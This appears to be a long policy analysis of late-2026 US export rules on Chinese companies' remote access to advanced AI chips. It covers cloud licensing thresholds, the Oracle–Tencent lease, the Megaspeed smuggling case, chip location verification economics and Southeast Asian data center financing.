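It is less clear whether providers must also add up the computing power that different customers rent. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from Amazon in Singapore. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule doesn't clearly resolve this. The preamble to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) doesn't help much, because it refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another.

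For a hyperscaler, the most important question in the rule could be whether BIS counts each customer separately or combines them. A provider has to watch only its biggest Chinese accounts if they are counted separately, but if they are combined, it has to keep a running total across every restricted customer in every linked site, including those that rent a single server. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to restricted customers from the rest. That would make the total easier to calculate but undo some of the sharing that makes a large cloud efficient.

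### Customers' customers and changes of use

The threshold covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, and BIS reads "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight, "for" includes access given to an unrestricted customer that trains AI models for a company in an arms-embargoed country, helps train them, or provides models to such a company.

The last of these could cover a lot of ordinary business. If a French AI company rents 1,000 H100s from Google in Belgium and supplies a model to a carmaker in Shanghai, Google might need a license, even though the carmaker never has access to the chips. It is unclear whether all 1,000 chips would count or only those that serve the carmaker. Google would also need to know about the carmaker in the first place, and French companies don't normally give their cloud provider a list of their clients.

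The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. Suppose Amazon puts 2,000 H100s in Ireland for European customers and later rents 800 of them to Alibaba. BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, so Amazon would need a license even though no chip had moved. Signing the rental contract without a license could lead to an export violation. Whoever has the hardware must get the license, even if they had no part in importing it.

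BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a license for specified items if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that they will be put to a restricted use. No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of approval.

### When a data center won't answer

A supplier such as Dell can't avoid the rule by not asking who a data center's customers are. To show that it doesn't know of a restricted use, it has to get information about the data center's customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

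This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask difficult questions, and an operator without good answers may struggle to buy chips. Suppliers must also warn recipients that renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies requires a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An operator that got the warning would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know the rule.

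Checking ownership is harder than checking an address. BIS wants to catch companies that use restructurings or spinoffs to get around the rule, so a provider can't rely only on a Singaporean customer's registration papers. If a holding company in the Cayman Islands owns the customer, the provider also has to find out who controls the holding company.

The one exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to rank products or posts. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this, it can't generate new content, and someone must report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could perhaps use the exception for chips used only to choose videos for users abroad, but not if it also used those chips to train a chatbot.

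A provider can apply the threshold by investigating who the customer is, without seeing any of the customer's data. The exception requires the provider to know what the customer is computing, which brings back all the problems of workload verification. In practice, a provider would probably rely on the customer's written promise.

### The February 2027 deadline

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to get a license to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as February 17, 2027, and says an operator must have received the license by then, not just applied for it. If BIS took three months to decide, only companies that applied almost immediately would get one in time.

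BIS doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million threshold. Companies can ask for clarification in public comments until January 19, but that leaves BIS only 29 days to respond before the deadline.

An operator that misses the deadline and keeps serving those customers may "face future export restrictions". A hyperscaler has to keep buying new chips to serve its other customers, so that threat matters more to it than losing any one Chinese customer.

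BIS also claims that some of these rentals were never legal. A 2023 rule required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this always included exports to a data center where such an entity was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, which seems fair given what BIS had previously told cloud companies.

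Nvidia has adopted a similar test, telling data center operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. But Nvidia's test appears to cover an operator's whole business, while BIS's covers each data center. An operator with ten sites could satisfy Nvidia even if ByteDance were the main user of one of them, which BIS would consider a violation unless the operator had a license. Hyperscalers' shared regions should pass the BIS test easily, but buildings they set aside for a single Chinese customer would fail it.

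### Are American cloud providers covered?

American providers are covered, since WilmerHale finds no exception for data centers that US-headquartered companies operate. Microsoft can bring GPUs to Malaysia without a license under the five-country requirement, but it would need one to rent ByteDance 800 H100s there.

Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's own chips don't offer a way out, because the control depends on a chip's export classification, not its maker.

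An American provider could keep a Chinese customer by moving its work to data centers in the United States. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't cover computing power rented from chips there, because the chips haven't gone abroad. Oracle was already renting H100s in the United States to ByteDance in 2024, according to a report in The Information that Engadget's *TikTok’s AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips* summarizes. It's odd for a national security rule to leave this gap, and few providers would want to rely on it for long.

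### What Oracle and the other hyperscalers have at stake

Oracle is the most clearly exposed provider. In early fall 2026, the Financial Times reported that Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, had agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced AI chips in Oracle's Southeast Asian data centers for five years. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026) put the value at about $7 billion, with roughly 30% due upfront. If the chips were H100s, the deal would have been 132 times the new threshold, but neither company has said which chips they are.

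On November 4, eleven days before BIS released its rule, the Financial Times reported that Oracle had canceled the lease. US officials had raised concerns with Oracle, and senior officials in Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had urged Tencent to support Chinese chips, according to RTTNews' *Oracle Reportedly Cancels $7 Bln Chip Leasing Deal With Tencent* (2026). Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company responded to its questions, according to Exame's *Oracle cancela acordo de US$ 7 bilhões com Tencent* (2026). If the report is right, Oracle gave up a deal that was legal at the time because the US government objected to the customer.

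The loss was small for a company of Oracle's size. It was $7 billion over five years, or $1.4 billion a year. *Oracle-Aktie gibt nach*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, compares this yearly amount with the revenue of at least $90 billion that Oracle expects in its 2027 fiscal year. The yearly loss is about 1.6% of that revenue.

Oracle may also be able to rent the chips to someone else. Tom's Hardware calculates that Tencent would have paid about $1.60 per chip per hour, well below the $2.80 market price for an H100. Oracle said in September that 97.9% of its GPUs were in use and that customers were renewing at an average premium of 20%. With demand that strong, losing Tencent might cost Oracle very little, and a new customer could even pay more. Oracle would lose more if demand fell and the chips sat idle.

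The upfront payment is harder to replace, because a new customer might not offer so much cash in advance. At 30 percent of $7 billion, it comes to $2.1 billion, and Oracle was raising $20 billion from investors that same week to pay for its expansion.

Oracle could have a bigger problem with ByteDance than with Tencent. Oracle is a major supplier to ByteDance in Asia, with several data centers in Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is ORCL Stock Sliding Overnight?*. The value of this business isn't public. But any Malaysian site where ByteDance has access to more than 12 million TPP would probably need a license by February 17, and a site where ByteDance uses most of the computing power could also raise questions about past exports.

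Much less information is available about the other hyperscalers. *Oracle-Aktie gibt nach* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba still have large leases with American providers, but names only Oracle. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell cloud services in Asia, so they presumably have some Chinese customers there. If those are mostly companies renting a few dozen GPUs, the three would lose little revenue unless BIS counted all their restricted customers together. Their larger cost would be finding out who owns each customer.

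### What Congress could add

BIS may not have the legal authority for every part of its rule. WilmerHale points out that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it control remote access through cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress hasn't passed the bill. A cloud company could argue in court that BIS can't regulate a service by calling it a transfer of chips, but the company would be suing the agency that decides its license applications.

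The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of that argument in BIS's favor. It would give the Commerce Department authority over Chinese companies' rental of computing power in overseas data centers, according to Reuters' summary in The Standard. BIS would still write the rules, so the act might not change what providers have to do, but it would make those rules harder to challenge. If the final wording covered access from abroad to chips in any country, Commerce could also close the gap for data centers inside the United States.

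The three chip measures in the negotiated defense package include the AI Overwatch Act but not the bill. The act deals with cloud customers less directly. To qualify for its exemption for trusted US companies, a hyperscaler that wanted faster exports would have to screen the customers who rent its chips. The act would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. If that review covered the November rule, a later administration would find it harder to relax the limits on Chinese cloud customers.

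The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act orders an assessment of ways to verify whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip. That wording covered little while most remote access was legal. Now that renting too much computing power to a Chinese company can break the law, Commerce could use the assessment to propose customer checks alongside location checks.

### Who can afford to screen customers?

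The hyperscalers have an advantage in meeting these duties. They already check customers against sanctions lists and employ export lawyers. Suppose a provider needs 20 more people to investigate ownership, at $240,000 each per year, the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for BIS staff. They would cost $4.8 million a year, which is about 0.005% of Oracle's expected revenue but 2.4% of the revenue of a neocloud that brings in $200 million.

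That comparison is a little unfair to the neocloud, which may have only a dozen customers, know them all well, and need one lawyer instead of 20 investigators. A small provider can also refuse the business. Engadget describes two small American cloud companies that turned down ByteDance and China Telecom in or before 2024 because the deals seemed to go against the spirit of the chip restrictions. Refusing obvious Chinese customers takes little effort, but it doesn't show a supplier who controls the remaining ones.

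A provider's size therefore helps most with complicated customers, such as a company with several layers of owners or a startup that sells models in many countries. A hyperscaler can investigate these customers and keep the ones that pass. A smaller provider may decide they aren't worth the trouble, and some of them will then go to a hyperscaler.

Providers would have to weigh this advantage against the revenue that only customer checks put at risk. In the earlier example, verifying 10,000 chips cost $715,000 a year. At that rate, location checks on the 100,000 chips that Tencent wanted would cost about $7 million a year, while the lease would have brought in $1.4 billion. Revenue isn't profit, and Oracle can probably find other customers, but no realistic location check could put that much revenue at risk.

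Customer checks also require providers to share information they would prefer to keep private. The rule requires details of a data center's customer checks and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer. It doesn't explicitly require a full customer list, but a nervous supplier might ask for one. That supplier could be Nvidia, whose chips compete with Google's and Amazon's. A hyperscaler that exports its own servers can keep more of this information in-house, though it would still have to show BIS its records on request.

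Customers may object too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that providers may have to amend their contracts to learn more about how customers use their computing power, and that customers may have to do the same with their own clients. A European bank that chose confidential computing so that Microsoft couldn't see its data might not like it if Microsoft had to ask who its clients are, even though Microsoft still couldn't see the data.

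For Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the advantage over smaller rivals probably outweighs these costs, as long as BIS counts customers separately and accepts written promises about how they use the chips. Oracle has more to lose because it has sought large Chinese contracts in the region where such contracts most worry the US government. It can afford to lose that revenue in a strong market, but would still have to explain to investors why the government can cancel its sales.

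## Would mandates put more overseas compute in American hyperscalers' hands?

A chip security mandate could push foreign customers toward Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, or it could help those customers buy their own chips. The outcome depends mostly on how the US government uses the verification results. The hyperscalers gain if verification is just another requirement for companies that already need export licenses, but they lose a selling point if BIS eases licensing for chips whose location can be verified. A Malaysian telecoms company, for example, could then buy GPUs almost as easily as rent them.

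The November 2026 licensing rule favors American companies in Southeast Asia, and several analysts expect the hyperscalers to benefit. But a mandated chip feature could have the opposite effect.

### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a dominant firm can hurt its competitors without cutting its own prices. In predatory pricing, a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave, then hopes to earn the money back. This is expensive for a big firm, which loses money on more sales than its victims do. Raising rivals' costs requires no early losses or large cash reserve. It can be profitable even if every rival survives, because a competitor with higher costs sells less. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals but is "virtually costless" to the dominant firm.

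Operator certification could put more overseas compute in American hyperscalers' hands. A hyperscaler already keeps an inventory, so certifying its chips would take little extra work. A neocloud that the Secretary of Commerce doesn't consider reliable would need audits or location checks instead.

Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm and many small ones that accept the market price. When the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) goes up, they supply less. The dominant firm can then sell the same amount as before at a higher price. It profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost. The price increase at unchanged output works out as:

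price increase = increase in small firms' marginal cost × (share × supply response) ÷ (share × supply response + demand response)

Here "share" is the small firms' share of the market. Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in the small firms' supply or in customers' total demand when the price changes by 1%.

Suppose neoclouds have 40% of a market, their supply response is 2, and the demand response is 1. If a mandate adds 10 cents to the neoclouds' cost of supplying a GPU-hour, the price rises by 4.4 cents. The hyperscalers gain if their own costs rise by less than that. But if customers can easily rent in another country, the demand response might be 5, and the price would rise by only 1.4 cents. The strategy therefore works best where customers can't rent abroad, for example where the law requires banks to keep data in the country.

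The model slightly overstates the hyperscalers' power over prices because it treats them as a single firm. Amazon would try to take Google's customers as well as Nebius's, which would hold prices down. However, a rule written purely to stop smuggling would have the same effect on prices as one that a dominant firm had asked for.

### Compliance costs, licenses and loans

The usual argument that mandates would entrench hyperscalers starts with fixed costs. The earlier example of 10,000 GPUs included two compliance employees and an outside audit, at $580,000 a year. If a neocloud with 1,000 GPUs needed the same team, it would pay $580 per GPU per year. With 80% of its GPUs rented out, that is about 8 cents per rented hour, or nearly 3% of a $3 hourly price. A hyperscaler with a million chips abroad might need ten times the staff and audits, but it would pay $5.80 per GPU per year, or less than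 a tenth of a cent per rented hour.

A 3% disadvantage matters in a business that relies on debt, but it probably wouldn't determine who owns the world's GPUs. The disadvantage shrinks quickly as a neocloud grows, to less than a cent an hour at 10,000 GPUs. Nvidia also gives away its monitoring software, so small operators don't have to pay to build their own.

Fixed costs also work differently from the costs in the formula. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrates on variable costs. An annual audit doesn't raise the cost of renting out one more GPU, so a neocloud already in business has no direct reason to supply less. The expense can still lead a small company to leave the market or never enter, which Salop and Scheffman's model also allows for.

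Licenses are a much bigger cost. In the earlier example, a three-month wait cost up to $52.6 million in lost rent on 10,000 GPUs, or $5,260 per GPU. That is about 90 times the $58 per GPU that the compliance team and audit would cost for a year. In the five countries covered by the November rule, most companies need that license unless they have a US parent. The strongest part of the entrenchment argument is therefore this difference in who has to wait for a license, not the price of verification.

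Waiting is especially hard on companies that borrow. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* describes an analysis by the French bank Natixis that cites a cost model from the data center firm American Compute. In that model, an operator that buys a cluster of Nvidia B200s mostly with debt must rent it out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs.

Suppose an operator normally has such a cluster 90% rented and earns 10% of a full month's rent above its costs each month. If the chips sit idle for three months while the bills continue, it loses 240% of a full month's rent. The operator would need 24 normal months to earn that back, which is a large part of a GPU's useful life.

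Lenders know this, and they can decline to finance a project even if BIS hasn't refused anything. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told CNA that lenders delay financing if a borrower can't say when its chips will arrive. He expects new projects by companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*.

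Hyperscalers are less exposed to this. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that they pay for their expansion from cash flow, bonds and private credit, whereas data centers in Southeast Asia rely mainly on bank loans. If a bank won't lend against a building in Johor, a local operator may be unable to go ahead, but Google could still fund it in other ways.

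### When a verified chip needs no American owner

Mandates might not entrench American hyperscalers. BIS restricts sales because it can't see what happens to a chip after export, so it prefers owners it trusts, many of which are American. If BIS could check a chip's location, the owner's reputation would matter less.

*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by the bill's supporters, makes this argument. It says BIS must now choose between imposing broad restrictions, which hinder smuggling but send customers to Chinese suppliers, and approving more exports but accepting more diversion. Location verification, it argues, would let American companies export more chips and let BIS concentrate on suspicious cases. The page is advocacy, and the June 2026 text only asks the Secretary for recommendations on more flexible controls, but the logic is sound if officials act on it.

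Companies that want to own their chips would gain most. Hendrichs lists telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects among those that the November rule hurts, and says that firms renting from an American cloud will feel it less. A telecoms company that wants 2,000 GPUs and can't get a license might rent them from a hyperscaler instead. At $3 per GPU-hour and 80% use, it would pay $42 million a year. If it could buy verified chips directly, the hyperscaler would lose most of that revenue and Nvidia would have another customer.

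Whether verification can replace a trusted owner depends on how good the check is and what officials are worried about. To use invented numbers, suppose an official will approve a shipment if the chance that someone diverts the chips to China without being caught is below 2%. Without a check, that chance is 1% for an American hyperscaler and 10% for a foreign operator. A location check would expose 90% of diversions.

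| | American hyperscaler holds the chips | Foreign operator holds the chips |
|---|---|---|
| No location check | 1%: approve | 10%: refuse |
| Location check | 0.1%: approve | 1%: approve |

Verification substitutes for American custody when the operator is foreign, because it lets the operator get approval for chips it would otherwise be refused. An American hyperscaler would get approval anyway, so verification only makes its chips a little more secure than custody alone does, and costs it a little money.

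Suppose the check exposes only 70% of diversions. The foreign operator's risk is then 3%, and the official still refuses. With these numbers, the check must expose at least 80% of diversions to help the operator. Below that level, a foreign company could pay for verification and still have to rent from Amazon.

The result also changes if the official worries about who uses the chips remotely. There might be a 3% chance that the foreign operator secretly rents too much computing power to a Chinese company, and a 0.5% chance that the hyperscaler does. A location check can't detect either. With the 90% check, the foreign operator's total risk would then be about 4% and the hyperscaler's 0.6%, so the official would again approve only the hyperscaler. Location checks can therefore replace custody by a hyperscaler when theft is the main concern, but they do much less to address remote use.

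Current law doesn't make the trade at all. A Malaysian company would still need a license even if every chip reported its location hourly.

Singapore may try to negotiate better terms. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November that Singapore could facilitate US checks on companies and on how they deploy advanced chips, according to The Business Times' *'Chilling effect': US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth*. The government has also begun talks with Washington on trusted access for companies in Singapore, CNA reports. No such deal exists yet, but one would let local operators offer government-backed inspections in place of an American parent company.

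### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based neocloud, is the main reason Washington now trusts foreign operators' promises so little. It emerged in 2023 when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, created a unit in Singapore, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts Megaspeed's reported purchases since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 GPUs.

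The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. That September, US officials visited the data center of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and found some of the chips still in boxes. They suspected the chips might be going to China but had no firm proof, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of smuggling.

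Commerce asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities in June. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list that month. But a Malaysian subsidiary apparently kept receiving large shipments for another eight months, according to New York Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes its figure for the later imports from Bloomberg. Nvidia has argued that it had Commerce's permission to ship.

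In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Alibaba had used Nvidia chips remotely at a data center in Johor through an arrangement with Megaspeed and Speedmatrix. The building's owner, YTL, called the allegations speculative. BIS then put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and several other companies on its trade blacklist, so their license applications face a presumption of denial. The Malaysian government said it would advise data centers not to host these companies, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*, on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET.

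Separately, Bloomberg reported on November 27 that a system of 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that received the equipment in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert equipment, and that it wouldn't say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. The Justice Department is still investigating.

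Location verification would have helped in only some of these cases. The Shanghai system would have either failed a check as soon as someone switched it on or stopped responding from its approved site. A check might have exposed it months before a journalist found serial numbers in Chinese documents. Chips still in boxes can't respond to a check, though an official with a delivery list would have known to ask about them. If Alibaba did use chips in Johor over the internet, those chips would have passed every location check.

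Audits alone would also have been an unreliable way to find the missing chips. For an operator with 136,000 GPUs, 72 missing chips are about 0.05% of the total. An auditor who picked 1,000 chips at random from the inventory would have only a 41% chance of picking any of the missing ones.

American custody would have made theft of the chips much less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily have kept Chinese companies from using them. Oracle reportedly agreed to rent about 100,000 chips to Tencent in the same region months before the November rule. The Megaspeed case is good evidence that officials need something more reliable than an operator's assurances, but weaker evidence that the chips need an American owner.

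Politically, though, the case has helped American providers. Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, said that it had a major impact on the government's willingness to regulate remote access, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He added that the US government might want to look into other countries later. If BIS added them to the five-country list, honest operators in more foreign countries would need licenses that their American competitors could skip.

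### What has happened in Southeast Asia since November?

Most forecasters expect American hyperscalers to benefit, including the brokerage CGS International and Natixis, which says they are "likely to gain as tenants shift toward US firms". The Business Times reports that DBS, Singapore's largest bank, sees higher risks for independent GPU clouds and for projects with Chinese customers. These predictions date from the first days after the announcement, and nobody has yet published figures showing that the hyperscalers' share has risen.

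Natixis has estimated how much business could move. In its base case, 32% of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners, tenants or other links to China. Malaysia and Thailand are above 45%, and Singapore is at about 15%. Outsiders don't know who rents much of this capacity, and if every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the four-country share would be 63%.

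Even if American companies took over all of that China-linked capacity, they would gain only a modest share of the world's data center capacity. DBS estimates that the five restricted countries have about 5.5 gigawatts, or 7% to 9% of the world total. If all of it were in Southeast Asia, the China-linked 32% would be about 1.8 gigawatts, or 2% to 3% of world capacity. At the higher estimate of 63%, it would be 4% to 6%. The real figures are lower because some of the 5.5 gigawatts is in Brazil. These figures also include ordinary data centers with few AI chips, so they are only a rough guide to the GPUs at stake.

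The owner of a data center often doesn't control the chips inside it. In Southeast Asia, companies built only 16% of data center capacity for their own use, compared with 48% in the United States. The rest is colocation, where a landlord rents space to other companies for their servers. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators, with 38% of the top ten's capacity, but their tenants may be Chinese. Two other top-ten operators, Bridge and DayOne, hold another 35%, and ByteDance is reportedly the largest tenant of each.

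Natixis groups Bridge with the China-linked operators and says the US exemption doesn't apply to them. But Bridge belongs to Bain Capital, an American firm. If Bain counts as its ultimate parent, Bridge could import chips under the exemption, though it would still need a license to give ByteDance a large amount of computing power.

A hyperscaler can take over space in these buildings without buying them. If ByteDance leaves a hall in Johor and Microsoft leases it, the landlord stays the same, but an American company now controls the computing power inside. Early signs suggest that landlords will prefer such tenants. Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific head, Serene Nah, said the company may favor customers who can import GPUs easily as it fills a new 50-megawatt site in Singapore. Keppel expects little effect on its Singapore business because it has already committed most of its space there to American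 hyperscalers.

The hyperscalers are less likely to win the Chinese customers. The remote access rule also covers American operators, and analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* doubt that hyperscalers will risk serving Chinese companies even from data centers inside the United States. The tenants that Natixis expects to shift must therefore be mostly non-Chinese. A hyperscaler might take over ByteDance's electricity supply, but it would need other customers to make use of it.

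Financing has reacted faster than ownership. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, a syndicated report, describes trouble with four loans:

| Borrower | Loan | Customer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders delayed a decision |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks reconsidered |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba and others | One bank declined, others asked more questions |
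| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

The four total about $7.8 billion, though delayed loans may still close. Five lenders considered pulling out of or not joining the Aolani loan, and some bankers privately called it dead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance*. DayOne also paused its plans for a US stock listing. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings expect lenders to stay cautious even if Washington withdraws the rule.

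Every borrower in the table has a large Chinese customer, so the loans are good evidence that lenders fear Chinese tenants, but not that they avoid foreign operators in general. A better test would be a Malaysian neocloud with only Malaysian and Japanese customers. If banks also refused to lend to that company, the headquarters exclusion would be the reason.

Nvidia has also halted deliveries. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a republished Financial Times story, reports that the company told manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro not to ship servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The rule gave shipments already in transit a 30-day grace period, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, so Nvidia may have been more cautious than necessary. An executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for a license. It isn't clear whether the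 halt covers American hyperscalers' orders. If it does, the exclusion will help them little until deliveries resume, except with servers they ship themselves.

The hyperscalers have their own political problem with building overseas. The day after the rule took effect, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

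### American, European and Asian neoclouds

The November rule divides neoclouds by nationality more than by size, so "neoclouds lose" is the wrong conclusion.

**American neoclouds** get the same exclusion as Microsoft. CoreWeave plans 360 megawatts of data center capacity in Indonesia by 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Rally After Sell-Off*. At about 2 kilowatts per GPU, that could power up to 180,000 GPUs, though cooling would use some of the power and reduce that number. If every batch of chips would otherwise wait three months for a license, the exclusion could save CoreWeave up to $950 million in lost rent. A local competitor would have to absorb that delay or pass it on to customers.

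CoreWeave would probably lose some of this advantage if verified chips became easier to license, since its Indonesian rivals could then get GPUs almost as quickly. Its interests here are closer to Amazon's than to Nebius's, although it has less cash than Amazon to survive a long halt in Nvidia's deliveries.

**European neoclouds** lose potential business in Southeast Asia more than existing business. Nebius plans to open two sites in India next year, and India isn't among the five countries. Nebius must run Nvidia's tracking software, which CoreWeave doesn't have to do, but that is a small burden compared with needing a license. The rule would hurt Nebius more if it wanted to follow its customers into Malaysia or if BIS added India to the list. Nebius would be one of the clearest beneficiaries if Commerce granted faster licenses in exchange for verification.

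The prospects of **Asian operators** vary widely with their customers. Aolani is in the worst position, because it needs a license to import chips and its main customer is ByteDance. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies use about 300 megawatts of AI computing capacity through neoclouds in four Asian countries. At 2 kilowatts and $3 an hour per GPU, with 80% utilization, that capacity would bring in roughly $3 billion a year, most of which is now at risk.

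An operator that serves local businesses mainly faces delays on new orders. It might make more money from the GPUs it already has, since the licensing backlog keeps competitors' new chips out of the country. In Salop and Scheffman's model, small firms' costs rise, but so does the market price, so their profits can rise or fall. Any gain would be brief, because the operator's GPUs lose value quickly and it would soon need licenses to replace them.

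These effects are hard to separate using share prices. In the week of the announcement, CoreWeave fell 26%, Nebius 30% and the Australian company IREN 36%. If investors had been reacting mainly to the five-country rule, IREN should have done best of the three, because its big new project is in South Australia, outside the restricted area. Instead, IREN fell most, and CoreWeave, which has the largest plans in Southeast Asia, fell least. This is consistent with the exclusion protecting American companies, but the whole sector was falling amid worries about its debts and turmoil at Nvidia, and all three shares rebounded 9% to 10% early the next Monday.

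### Why a license rule is weak evidence about chip features

A license requirement restricts who may receive a chip, while a chip security mechanism is used to check where the chip is afterward. The two could have opposite effects on a company like Nebius, which loses when it has to wait for a license but might gain if it could use the mechanism to prove that it should get one.

They also create different kinds of risk. A lender can budget for a location check, since even a high estimate of its cost is a small fraction of the price of a GPU, but it can't plan the same way around a license that may take one month or six, or never arrive. Most of the financing trouble since November comes from uncertainty about licenses. A mandate with clear technical standards wouldn't necessarily create that kind of uncertainty, but a vague one could, especially if Commerce were slow to decide which operators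 it considered reliable.

The effects of the November events are hard to separate, even from one another. BIS introduced the five-country license and the worldwide limit on Chinese customers on the same day, during a leadership crisis at Nvidia, and Nvidia then halted shipments. If hyperscalers' share of Southeast Asian computing power rises next year, any of these could be the reason.

GPU rental prices may help show how the rule affects the market. Garcia Herrero lists them among the early signs to watch, along with Malaysia's server imports and whether hyperscalers take up the space that Chinese tenants leave. If the rule mostly keeps new chips away from foreign operators, GPUs in the region should become scarcer and rents should rise, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. If it mostly drives out Chinese customers, rents should fall. Hyperscalers could expand in either case,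 but only rising rents would suggest that they were profiting from their rivals' higher costs.

The effect of a chip feature on its own is easier to isolate in Finland, where Nebius has to run Nvidia's tracking software but doesn't need a license under the geographic rules. If Nebius keeps borrowing and building as easily as CoreWeave does, tracking alone probably isn't enough to push customers toward American providers. If its European customers start leaving because of the software, the feature has a cost that isn't included in the published estimates.

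## What could stop American cloud providers from expanding their hold abroad?

US export rules favor cloud companies that are American and keep control of their chips. Many foreign governments and customers see those same qualities as a problem, because an American company has to obey American courts. Some want to own the hardware themselves, or at least have a local company run it. The cloud companies also face an obstacle at home, since President Trump said on November 20, 2026, that he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centers in other countries.

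### How the CLOUD Act reaches data abroad

The law that worries foreign customers most is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. It came out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. US investigators got a warrant for the emails in 2013, Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress passed the act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider within reach of US courts must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the server is in another country.

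Investigators still need a warrant, a court order or a subpoena, depending on the type of data. The act doesn't require providers to break encryption, so if a German bank holds its own keys, Amazon might have to hand over files that nobody at Amazon can read. Encryption helps less with AI, because a GPU normally has to work on readable data. Confidential computing reduces this problem by shielding the data while the chip uses it.

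Such disclosures seem to be rare. Amazon says that since it began reporting on these requests in 2020, it hasn't given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. But a ministry choosing a provider for the next ten years also cares whether they could happen in the future. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval, though he said it had never happened.

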